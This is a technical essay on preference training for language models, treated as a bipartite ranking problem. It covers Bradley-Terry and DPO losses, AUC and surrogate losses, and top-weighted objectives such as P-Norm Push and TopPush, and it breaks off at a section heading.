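# Is separating good from bad outputs the right goal for preference training?

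## Preference training as sorting outputs into good and bad

Preference training comes after a language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Developers collect several of the model's answers to the same request, mark some as better than others, and adjust the model so that answers like the better ones become more likely. The method suits qualities that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as tone or judgement about what to refuse. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits preference training with the success of ChatGPT, though it is now one part of a longer training process.

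The mathematics closely resembles bipartite ranking, an older machine learning problem in which a program learns to score good items above bad ones. The program can aim to put as many good-bad pairs as possible in the right order, or mainly to keep bad items away from the top of the list. Both goals are reasonable, but they can conflict. The difference matters for a language model because a single dangerous answer can outweigh thousands of well-sorted ones.

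### From samples to pairs

A language model responds to a prompt, the text that a user gives it, by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the output is complete, so the same prompt run twice usually gives two different outputs. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

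Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, which covers a family of open Japanese models. They sampled four outputs per prompt and had another language model score them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or, for safety prompts, from 1 to 5 for safety. The highest-scoring output became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the preferred output scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points. For a safety pair, the preferred output had to score above 3 and lead by at least 1 point.

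Human labellers often give finer judgements than "better" and "worse". Lambert reports that some early projects collected preferences on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to a binary signal before training. Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

Developers reduce rankings in a similar way. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank between four and nine outputs per prompt and split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine outputs gave 36 pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) points out that many academic studies go further by scoring several outputs and keeping only the top and bottom ones. The practice is still common. The pipeline in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) samples eight candidates and keeps two, and *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025)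 cites earlier evidence that five samples per prompt are enough for significant gains.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, give a reason for keeping the extremes. They show that a larger pool widens the gap between the two outputs and makes each comparison more informative, but leaves few comparisons among middling outputs. However, it isn't clear that the rejected output should be as bad as possible. In the experiments of *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), it was important to reject an output about two standard deviations below the mean reward. The paper's recipe therefore rejects the lowest-reward output of five random samples, even when the preferred one comes from a much larger pool.

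Small pools also limit what the data can contain. If the policy writes a certain kind of output once in 10,000 tries, it will appear among four samples for only about one prompt in 2,500. Developers can deliberately build pairs for dangers they anticipate. The safety data in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) pair the model's ordinary answer, as the rejected output, with a refusal that the same model wrote under special instructions.

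### Two routes to a trained policy

Both common ways of using the pairs rest on the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. It assumes that each output *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden quality *r(x, y)*, its reward, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^- \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

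Equal rewards give each output a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 2 gives the better one 88%.

**Reward model, then reinforcement learning.** On this route developers first train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single number. For every preferred output $y^+$ and rejected output $y^-$, training lowers the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

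When the reward model gives both outputs in a pair the same score, the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred output 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores that output 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore corrects the reward model most strongly on pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

The policy then writes new outputs, the reward model rates them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes highly rated outputs more likely. Left alone, this process would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage:

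$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. Beta sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among outputs that the reward model can rate accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

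**Direct training on the pairs.** Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, in which the policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z(x)* is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for every output to a prompt, so it cancels when one output's reward is subtracted from another's. What remains, written *s(x, y)* below, goes into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the reward, and the result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

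$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y^+)-s(x,y^-)\big),\qquad s(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Each DPO training step raises the preferred output's probability relative to the rejected one's, most strongly for pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO doesn't generate new outputs during training, so it takes much less compute than methods that do.

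*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses the same model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs for DPO and to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Lambert finds that reinforcement learning does slightly better than DPO in controlled comparisons, but DPO is still widely used because it is simpler. The choice of beta varies a good deal. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.5, and the Index SLM developers set it to 0.1.

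### Three scores for the same output

Most pairwise preference losses share one shape. As *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) sets out, they take some score, subtract the rejected output's score from the preferred output's, and apply a penalty to the difference. But three different numbers can serve as "the score":

- The **reward** is the reward model's rating of an output.
- The **log-probability** is $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, the sum of the policy's log-probabilities for each token. It determines how often the policy writes the output.
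- The **implicit reward** is $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which records how far training has raised or lowered the output's probability. DPO acts on this number.

Implicit rewards and log-probabilities can rank the same pair of outputs differently. Suppose the reference model produces a good output with probability 0.001 and a bad one with probability 0.1, and training moves these to 0.004 and 0.05. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are about 0.14 for the good output and −0.07 for the bad one, which is the right order. But the log-probabilities are −5.5 for the good output and −3.0 for the bad one, so the policy still produces the bad output more than twelve times as often.

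This happens in real models too. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested open models of that period, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, and found that most gave the preferred output the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. Length explains some of this, because preferred outputs tend to be longer and each extra token lowers an output's total log-probability. Still, they consider the log-probability ranking more important in practice than the implicit-reward ranking, because users receive outputs sampled from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model.

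### The ranking problem underneath

In bipartite ranking, each item is labeled positive or negative, and the task is to learn a scoring function that ranks positives above negatives. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) defines the error as the probability that a random positive scores below a random negative, with ties broken at random. One minus this error is the AUC, the standard measure of success. The parts of this setup correspond to preference training as follows.

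| Bipartite ranking | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Item | An output together with its prompt |
| Positive item | Good output (acceptable or preferred) |
| Negative item | Bad output (unacceptable or rejected) |
| Scoring function | Reward, implicit reward or log-probability |
| Misordered pair | A bad output that scores above a good one |

Preference training fits ranking theory closely but not exactly. Ranking theory compares any positive with any negative, whereas preference data compare outputs to the same prompt. Preference labels are also relative. Lambert notes that a preferred output may be wrong if the alternative is worse, and that a rejected output may be acceptable.

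A two-way label doesn't record how bad an output is. Under the LLM-jp-4 rules, a safety pair scored 5 and 4 enters training with the same labels as a pair scored 5 and 1. A slightly careless answer and a dangerous one both become "rejected", and neither the Bradley-Terry nor the DPO loss distinguishes between them.

The largest difference is that a search engine lists items in order, whereas a policy samples outputs. Only the order matters in a list. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* accordingly notes that any strictly increasing transformation of an optimal score is also optimal. When a policy samples, the size of each probability matters as much as the order. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, object to ranking accuracy on stored pairs for this reason. A change to the policy can improve the order of the stored outputs while moving probability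 onto other bad outputs missing from the dataset.

### Three meanings of "worst output"

"Worst" is ambiguous here, and the theory of ranking uses it differently from most discussions of safety.

The **top-scored bad output** is the bad output with the highest score. For example, a reward model might rate a friendly, well-written reply about train times above most of the correct replies, even though it quotes last year's timetable. Top-weighted objectives, the alternatives to AUC in ranking theory, penalise a bad item more heavily the more good items it outranks, so they penalise this kind of output heavily. *Top Rank Optimization in Linear Time* (2014) stresses that AUC does not focus on accuracy at the top of the ranking.

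The **most harmful output** is the one that would do the most damage, whatever its score or probability. An answer that recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner, which gives off toxic gas, is far worse than one that gives a wrong timetable. It may already have the lowest score, in which case there is no ranking error for a ranking objective to correct.

A **rare bad output** is a bad output that the policy produces with low but non-zero probability. A recipe assistant might write "tablespoon" instead of "teaspoon" of salt once in a million conversations. The error does little harm, but a test of a few thousand conversations would probably miss it.

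One output can be all three, and those cases worry people most. But a method that deals with one kind may not affect the others. The "worst" output in a best-and-worst data pipeline is different again, because it is the lowest-scored sample, at the opposite end of the list from the top-scored bad output. If the judge overrates a bad output, that output is more likely to be labeled preferred than rejected.

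### Three things to want from training

The reinforcement learning objective aims for **good answers on average**, as rated by the reward model. Zhang and Ranganath argue for the win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the policy's output to a competitor's. They prove that only win rate, or a variant that rescales the preference probabilities, respects both what judges prefer and how often the policy writes each output. Rare outputs have little effect on any such average. On a five-point safety scale, an output with a probability of one in a million can lower the mean score by at most 0.000004.

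**A good answer when the best of several is selected**

In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N outputs, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Lambert says that related techniques often run in the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products. Bad outputs do no harm as long as they score low, even if they are common. A bad output that outscores the good ones spoils the result whenever it appears, and a larger N makes that more likely.

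**No severe failure across very many uses.** If each use carries an independent probability *p* of a severe failure, the chance of at least one in *m* uses is $1-(1-p)^m$. If *p* is one in a million, a thousand test conversations have a 0.1% chance of producing a failure, while ten million real ones are nearly certain to produce one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted such failures from small tests. They measured how likely each query was to draw out a given behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis, and found that the largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that slightly rewording a request without changing its meaning can alter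 the probability of a harmful answer, so a single query is a poor guide to the risk.

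## The pairwise objective and what it counts

AUC stands for "area under the ROC curve", and ROC for "receiver operating characteristic". Yang and Ying (2022), in *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI*, trace the method to operators of military radar receivers in 1941. An operator who reports fainter blips misses fewer aircraft but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots this trade-off for every threshold of blip strength the operator could use.

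### From the ROC curve to a count of pairs

Suppose a developer accepts every output that scores above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of good outputs that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of bad ones that do. As the threshold falls, both rates rise from 0 to 1, and the ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. If every good output scores above every bad one, the curve goes straight up and then straight across, and the area under it is 1. Random scores give roughly a diagonal line and an area of 0.5.

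For a finite list, the curve is a staircase. As we go down the list from the highest score, each good output moves the curve one step up and each bad output moves it one step to the right. Take five outputs in the order good, bad, good, good, bad. The first bad output adds a column half a unit wide and one third of a unit high, because one of the three good outputs ranks above it. The second adds a column of the same width and full height. The total area under the curve is 1/6 + 1/2, or 4/6.

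The height of each column is the share of good outputs that outrank that bad output. Adding up the columns therefore counts the good-bad pairs in the right order. With $n_+$ good outputs, $n_-$ bad ones and no ties,

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\mathbf{1}\big[s(y_i^+)>s(y_j^-)\big]=1-\frac{\text{misordered pairs}}{n_+n_-}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, 4 of the 6 pairs are in the right order. A tied pair counts as half right.

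*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* gives a short proof for continuous scores. Choosing a false positive rate uniformly at random and using the threshold that produces it is the same as using the score of a random bad output as the threshold. The average height of the curve is therefore the chance that a random good output scores higher than a random bad one. *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking* (Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis, 2021) notes that the count is also the classical statistic used in the Mann-Whitney test, which tests whether one group tends to have larger values than another.

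AUC doesn't depend on how common bad outputs are, as *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) notes. This makes it more informative than plain accuracy on lopsided data. If 1% of outputs are bad, a program that calls everything good is 99% accurate, but its AUC is only 0.5. However, AUC also doesn't show what share of the outputs that pass a threshold are bad. Suppose a threshold passes 90% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones. If half of all outputs are bad, about 1% of those that pass are bad. If 99% of all outputs are bad, more than half of those that pass are bad, even though the ROC curve and the AUC are the same in both cases.

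### Two scorers

A set of 1,000 good outputs and 1,000 bad ones gives a million pairs of one good and one bad output. Scorer A ranks one bad output above every good one. Scorer B ranks 200 bad outputs above the 500 lowest-scored good ones. Both rank every other pair correctly.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Order, from the top | 1 bad, 1,000 good, 999 bad | 500 good, 200 bad, 500 good, 800 bad |
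| Misordered pairs | 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 | 200 × 500 = 100,000 |
| AUC | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| Highest-scored output | Bad | Good |

A is much the better scorer by AUC, although its highest-scored output is bad. Its AUC would be the same if it had instead ranked 999 good outputs first, then all 1,000 bad outputs, then the last good one.

The ROC curves show where each scorer is stronger. B reaches a true positive rate of 0.5 at a false positive rate of 0. A's true positive rate stays at 0 until the false positive rate reaches 0.001, then rises straight to 1. So B is better if no bad outputs can be tolerated, and A is better at false positive rates from 0.001 up to 0.2, after which they are level. When curves cross like this, any single-number summary has to give more weight to some parts of the curve than to others. Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis accordingly treat AUC as one of several summaries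 of the ROC curve, including some that concentrate on the top of the list.

Which scorer is more useful depends on how the scores are used. Consider best-of-N sampling, with outputs drawn at random from these 2,000 with replacement. With four draws, selecting with A gives a bad output about 6% of the time, mostly because all four draws were bad, while selecting with B does so about 16% of the time. With 64 draws, A still fails about 3% of the time, whenever the draws include the one bad output it overrates. B fails only about once in 100 million attempts, because all 64 draws would have to miss its 500 top-ranked good outputs.

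McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUC gives ranking errors the same weight wherever they occur in the list. Swapping a bad output with a good one immediately below it always raises AUC by the same amount, which is one millionth in the example above. A related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, rises more for swaps near the top. McDermott and colleagues consider equal weighting sensible when nobody knows how a model will be used. If false positives are the more serious error, they say, a measure should favour corrections at high scores, and if false negatives are more serious, it should favour corrections at low scores.

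AUC penalises A's top-scored bad output more than any one of B's misplaced outputs, because A's outranks 1,000 good outputs and each of B's outranks 500. But the penalty grows only in proportion to the number of good outputs outranked, while top-weighted objectives make it grow faster.

### Ranking as classification of pairs

Counting pairs turns ranking into a classification problem. The classifier takes two items and predicts which should come first, rather than labeling a single item good or bad. If it does this by comparing the items' scores, its error rate on good-bad pairs is 1 − AUC, apart from ties.

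*Active Sampling of Pairs and Points for Large-scale Linear Bipartite Ranking* (Shen and Lin, 2017) describes how this works for a linear scorer, which multiplies each feature of an item by a weight and adds up the results. For every good-bad pair, the method subtracts the bad item's features from the good item's, then trains a standard classifier to give each difference a positive value. A positive value means that the good item scores higher, so the same weights can rank individual items.

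A more general pair classifier might place X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, so its decisions have to be converted into a single order. *An efficient reduction of ranking to classification* (2007) shows that this conversion need not increase expected regret in the bipartite case. Regret is the amount by which an error rate exceeds the lowest one achievable. According to *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, an earlier method guaranteed only that regret would at most double. Preference training avoids this problem because its losses compare scores, which can't form a cycle.

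The practical difficulty is the number of pairs. A thousand good and a thousand bad items make a million pairs, and ten times as many items make a hundred million. Classifying items one at a time takes less computation, but Shen and Lin explain that it often minimises only an upper bound on the number of misordered pairs, which can make the ranking worse. In their experiments on 14 large datasets, training on 8,000 carefully chosen pairs usually gave better rankings than rival methods, including one that used every pair.

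### The weight each pair receives

Training adjusts a model in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. A count of misordered pairs gives no such direction. If a bad output scores 3 points higher than a good one, narrowing the gap to 2.9 doesn't change the count, which changes only when the two scores cross. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, note that optimising AUC directly is often computationally intractable. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function of the margin *m*, the good output's score minus the bad output's.

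The surrogates differ in how much weight they give each pair in training. The weight is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. The table lists the weights for five common surrogates, with the target margin set to 1 for those that need one.

| Surrogate | Loss | Weight at *m* = −10 | *m* = −5 | *m* = 0 | *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-m)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
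| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | 22,026 | 148 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Squared hinge | $\max(0,1-m)^2$ | 22 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Square | $(1-m)^2$ | 22 | 12 | 2 | −4 |

The hinge loss gives the same weight to every pair that falls short of the target. The logistic weight rises as a misordering grows but levels off at 1, so a bad output that leads by 10 points gets almost the same correction as one that leads by 5. The exponential weight grows so fast that a single mislabeled output with a high score can dominate training. The squared hinge weight grows steadily with the size of the error and is zero for pairs that are already well separated. The square loss treats misordered pairs the same way but pushes well-separated pairs back together, which is why its last entry is negative.

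The Bradley-Terry and DPO losses are both logistic, so they give each misordered pair a weight between 0.5 and 1. A's 1,000 misordered pairs have a total weight of at most 1,000, and B's 100,000 have a total of at least 50,000. B's errors therefore get at least 50 times as much correction, however far A's bad output outscores the good ones. Under the exponential loss, A's errors could get more correction than B's. If A's bad output outscored every good one by 10 points, its pairs would have a total weight of 22 million.

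A surrogate should also lead to the right ranking, which for AUC orders outputs by their probability of being good. Gao and Zhou call a loss consistent with AUC if minimising it also maximises AUC, given unlimited data and no restriction on the scorer. They prove that the logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses are consistent and that the plain hinge loss is not.

The hinge loss can tie two outputs even when one should rank higher. Suppose that three equally common outputs have a 40%, 45% and 60% chance of being labeled good. Considered alone, each pair has its lowest expected hinge loss when the scores are exactly 1 point apart, but three scores can't all be 1 point apart. The expected loss over all the pairs is lowest when the scores are 0, 0 and 1, which ties the 40% and 45% outputs.

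### When training stops correcting the worst misorderings

Consistency describes where training would end up under ideal conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that training will get there. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that pairwise training can enter regions where severely misordered pairs (those with a large gap in scores) remain common but the updates no longer do much to correct them.

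Training software seldom uses all the pairs at once. It draws a minibatch of *B* positive and *B* negative examples, averages the push from all *B*² pairs, and takes a small step. Each step is the average movement across all possible minibatches plus random variation that depends on the examples drawn. Chen and colleagues measure both parts in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss from severely misordered pairs. Pushes from different pairs can cancel out, so the average movement in this direction may be weak even when there are many such pairs. Progress then depends on the random variation.

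The variance of the update in that direction splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}=\frac{V_++V_-}{B}+\frac{V_{\pm}}{B^2}$$

$V_+$ comes from differences between individual positive examples, $V_-$ from differences between individual negative ones, and $V_\pm$ from particular combinations of the two. $V_+$ and $V_-$ normally dominate because the *B*² pairs contain only 2*B* examples, so one unusual example affects *B* pairs at once and moves the whole average. But $V_+$ and $V_-$ almost vanish if the average effect in this direction is nearly the same for all positive examples and nearly the same for all negative ones. The variance then drops from order 1/*B* to order 1/*B*², and the time needed to cover a fixed distance by random movement rises from order *B* to order *B*².

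Less randomness is a problem here because it removes the remaining way out. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated point that starts in one valley and must cross a ridge to reach another. They ran the simulation 12,000 times at each noise level, with *B* = 8 and 180 steps per run. The point escaped in 76% of runs when the variance was of order 1/*B*, but in only 3% when it was of order 1/*B*². The landscape was artificial and the noise level was set by hand, so the simulation shows what such a drop in variance would do, but not whether it happens in real training.

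Measurements on trained models suggest that it happens partially. Chen and colleagues froze models at various stages of training and measured how the variance changed as *B* rose from 4 to 64. On logarithmic axes, the slope is −1 if the variance is proportional to 1/*B* and −2 if it is proportional to 1/*B*². The measured slopes lay between −1.03 and −1.10 where the average correction was strong, and between −1.14 and −1.60 where it was weak.

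They also tried restoring the missing randomness by adding random pushes back and forth along the corrective direction to partly trained image classifiers. Of 40 runs, 8 recovered, 19 got worse and 13 showed no clear effect. Equally large pushes in random directions had no clear effect in 38 of 40 runs. The direction evidently matters, but adding noise along it hurt more often than it helped. This supports the theory less than the variance measurements do, because it doesn't show that a lack of noise held the models back.

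### Results on vision and language tasks

The choice of loss made a large difference. Chen and colleagues compared the five surrogates with ordinary cross-entropy classification, which scores each example separately. They used text tasks and image tasks, such as telling melanoma from harmless moles. Their largest model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that they adapted to output a single score. The table shows its AUC on four text tasks. In three of them, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The "warm-up" column is for models trained with cross-entropy before switching to the logistic loss.

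| Task | Cross-entropy | Hinge | Logistic | Squared hinge | Logistic after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, follows or neither | 0.967 | 0.806 | 0.912 | 0.966 | 0.946 |
| WANLI, follows or neither | 0.865 | 0.622 | 0.711 | 0.864 | 0.839 |
| ANLI round 3, contradicts or neither | 0.724 | 0.520 | 0.693 | 0.720 | 0.705 |
| GoEmotions, fear or not | 0.952 | 0.934 | 0.927 | 0.963 | 0.945 |

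The hinge and logistic losses did worse than the squared hinge on all four tasks, and on ANLI the hinge was barely better than chance. This fits how the losses weight pairs. When every pair in a minibatch falls short of the target margin, the hinge weights them all equally, so its update doesn't reflect which pairs are worst, while the squared hinge gives the worst pairs the most weight. However, the plain hinge beat the squared hinge on one test of grading eye disease from retinal images, and cross-entropy, which doesn't compare pairs, did as well as the squared hinge on the three sentence-pair tasks in the table.

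Cross-entropy also explains the benefit of a warm-up. If a negative example outscores a positive one by at least *M*, then either the positive scores below −*M*/2 or the negative scores above *M*/2, and cross-entropy penalises both. Chen and colleagues show that the share of such pairs can't exceed the cross-entropy loss, summed over the two classes, divided by $\log(1+e^{M/2})$. For example, a loss of 0.2 means that at most about 9% of pairs can be misordered by 4 points or more. In their image experiments, a warm-up helped less on average when training started from a pretrained model. Preference training always starts from one, but so did the Qwen runs, and a warm-up still improved the results of the logistic loss on all four tasks.

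All of these models are classifiers that score fixed examples and generate no text, so the experiments don't measure how often a preference-trained policy would write a bad output. Chen and colleagues compared every positive example in a minibatch with every negative one, whereas DPO normally uses ready-made pairs and doesn't compare outputs from different pairs. With *B* independent pairs, the variance is $(V_++V_-+V_\pm)/B$, which stays at order 1/*B* even if $V_+$ and $V_-$ vanish. The drop to 1/*B*² could therefore affect set-level losses, which compare whole groups of good and bad outputs, but not ordinary DPO. The logistic weight levels off in both the Bradley-Terry and DPO losses, because this effect comes from the loss itself.

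## Objectives that weight the top of the ranking

People who use a search engine or a film recommender rarely read past the first few results, so a mistake near the top of the list matters more than one lower down. *The P-Norm Push* (Rudin, 2009) therefore introduces a training objective with a setting, *p*, that controls how strongly it concentrates on the top. At *p* = 1 the objective is equivalent to AUC, and as *p* grows it comes to depend only on the top-scored bad item.

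### A price on height

Rudin defines the height of a bad item as the number of good items that score no higher than it does. A bad item with a height of zero ranks below every good item. The sum of the heights is the number of misordered pairs, so minimising it is the same as maximising AUC, apart from ties.

To concentrate on the top, Rudin puts a price on each height before adding them up, and makes the price rise faster than the height. Many price functions would work, but Rudin mostly uses a power of the height:

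$$R_p=\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}h_j^{\,p},\qquad h_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\mathbf{1}\big[s(y_i^+)\le s(y_j^-)\big]$$

Doubling a bad item's height doubles its penalty at *p* = 1, quadruples it at *p* = 2, and multiplies it by 16 at *p* = 4.

Rudin's first illustration ranks four good and four bad items, with *p* set to 4, and then swaps one neighbouring good-bad pair.

| Order, from the top | Heights of the bad items | Misordered pairs | Cost at *p* = 4 |
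|---|---|---|---|
| Original: good, good, bad, bad, good, bad, good, bad | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 5 | 16 + 16 + 1 + 0 = 33 |
| Swap at the bottom: good, good, bad, bad, good, bad, bad, good | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 16 + 16 + 1 + 1 = 34 |
| Swap near the top: good, bad, good, bad, good, bad, good, bad | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 81 + 16 + 1 + 0 = 98 |

Each swap adds one misordered pair and lowers AUC from 11/16 to 10/16, but the loss rises by 65 for the swap near the top and by 1 for the swap at the bottom.

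The second illustration compares two scorers that rank the same 14 items in opposite orders. The first puts two good items at the top, then five bad, five good and two bad. It misorders 25 pairs, because five bad items each outrank five good ones. The second misorders 24 pairs, because two bad items each outrank all seven good ones and five more each outrank two. The second scorer is therefore slightly better by AUC, and its loss is also lower at *p* = 2 (118 against 125). At *p* = 3 its loss is higher (726 against 625) because of the two bad items at the top.

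For training, Rudin replaces each count with a surrogate loss, and the choice of surrogate changes how strongly a given *p* weights the top of the ranking. In the example with 14 items, the preferred scorer changes between *p* = 3 and *p* = 4 under the exponential loss, but only between *p* = 6 and *p* = 7 under the logistic loss.

The push changes the weight each pair receives in training. It takes the bad item's total loss over all the good items, raises it to the power *p* − 1, and multiplies the pair's usual weight under the surrogate by the result and by *p*. With the logistic loss alone, no misordered pair has a weight above 1, but with a push the weight can be far higher if the bad item outranks many good ones.

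Scorer A, which ranks one bad output above all 1,000 good ones, has a loss of $1{,}000^p$. Scorer B, which ranks each of 200 bad outputs above 500 good ones, has a loss of $200\times500^p$.

| *p* | Cost of A | Cost of B | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | A |
| 2 | 1 million | 50 million | A |
| 7 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | A |
| 8 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | B |

A's bad output is twice as high as each of B's, so every increase of 1 in *p* doubles its penalty relative to theirs. It takes between seven and eight doublings to outweigh B's 200 errors. If B had misplaced only three outputs, *p* = 2 would have been enough. With a small *p*, the objective can therefore still favour a scorer that puts a bad output first, if the alternative makes many errors in the middle of the list.

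A stronger push usually lowers AUC. Rudin trained scorers with values of *p* from 1 to 64 on three small datasets and tested them on new examples. Between *p* = 1 and *p* = 64, AUC fell from 0.837 to 0.829 on simulated telescope data, from 0.680 to 0.634 on radar signals, and from 0.774 to 0.733 on Boston housing data, but the top of the list improved. On the telescope data, the loss measured at *p* = 16 fell by 84%. After taking the sixteenth root, this is a reduction of only about 11% in the height of the worst-placed bad items.

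Rudin also found that the choice of *p* sometimes hardly matters. A very simple scorer may be unable to produce a better ranking, while a very flexible one can order nearly all its training examples correctly whatever *p* is. The effect on the training set was largest for scorers between these extremes. This is a reason to expect a push to have less effect in a large reward model than in Rudin's experiments, at least on the training pairs.

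### When one bad item sets the cost

The costs above grow without limit as *p* rises, but their *p*-th roots settle down. A's is 1,000 at every *p*. B's is about 970 at *p* = 8 and 543 at *p* = 64, and it approaches 500. In the limit, only the greatest height counts:

$$R_\infty=\max_j h_j$$

*Sparse Support Vector Infinite Push* (Rakotomamonjy, 2012) describes a method of this kind, Infinite Push, which Agarwal introduced in 2011. It replaces the counts with hinge losses and minimises the largest total for any bad item. This objective doesn't depend on how many other bad items rank almost as high, so B's penalty would still be 500 if it had misplaced one bad output instead of 200.

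Infinite Push is slow because it works with every good-bad pair. *Top Rank Optimization in Linear Time* presents a faster method, TopPush. The highest-scoring bad item has the most good items ranked below it, so TopPush compares each good item only with that one. With 1,000 good and 1,000 bad items, this takes 1,000 comparisons instead of a million. On a dataset of 768 diabetes records, TopPush took about 5 milliseconds and Infinite Push took 26 seconds. TopPush ranked 12.3% of the good items above every bad one, close to Infinite Push's 11.9%. A standard pairwise method ranked 8.7% above every bad one but had a higher AUC than TopPush, 0.801 against 0.780.

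The same paper explains why a high AUC guarantees so little about the top of the ranking. Each bad output outranks some share of the good outputs. The AUC error (1 − AUC) is the average of these shares, and the TopPush loss is the largest. With *n* bad outputs, the largest share is at least the average and at most *n* times the average. Scorer A reaches that upper limit, since it has 1,000 bad outputs, an average share of 0.001 and a largest share of 1. AUC alone can guarantee that half the good outputs rank above every bad one only if it is at least 0.9995 with 1,000 bad outputs, or 0.9999995 with a million.

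TopPush has a weaker guarantee on new data than its training objective might suggest. Its theorem limits how many new good items rank below more than a small fraction of the bad ones. That fraction is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of bad training examples, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many examples. Even then, the theorem only covers ranking good items above most bad items, not above the top-scored one.

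Relying on a single item also makes the objective fragile. *General Framework for Binary Classification on Top Samples* (Adam, Mácha and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. Bad items fill the left half of a square and good items fill the right half, but one bad item lies far out to the right. A linear scorer that increases from left to right handles every item correctly except this outlier. But its TopPush loss is 2.5, while a scorer that gives every item the same score has a loss of 1, so training ends with the useless scorer.

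To fix this, Adam and colleagues use the average score of the *k* highest-scored bad items as the threshold. In this example, the useful scorer then has the lower loss when *k* is at least 5. In a comparison of 14 methods across nine datasets, the averaged version placed higher on average than TopPush at ranking good items above the top-scored bad one. It can still fail if there are many outliers, and a good item mislabeled as bad can do the same damage as a real outlier. A more flexible scorer might avoid the problem by learning to give the outlier a low score.

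### Other ways to define the top

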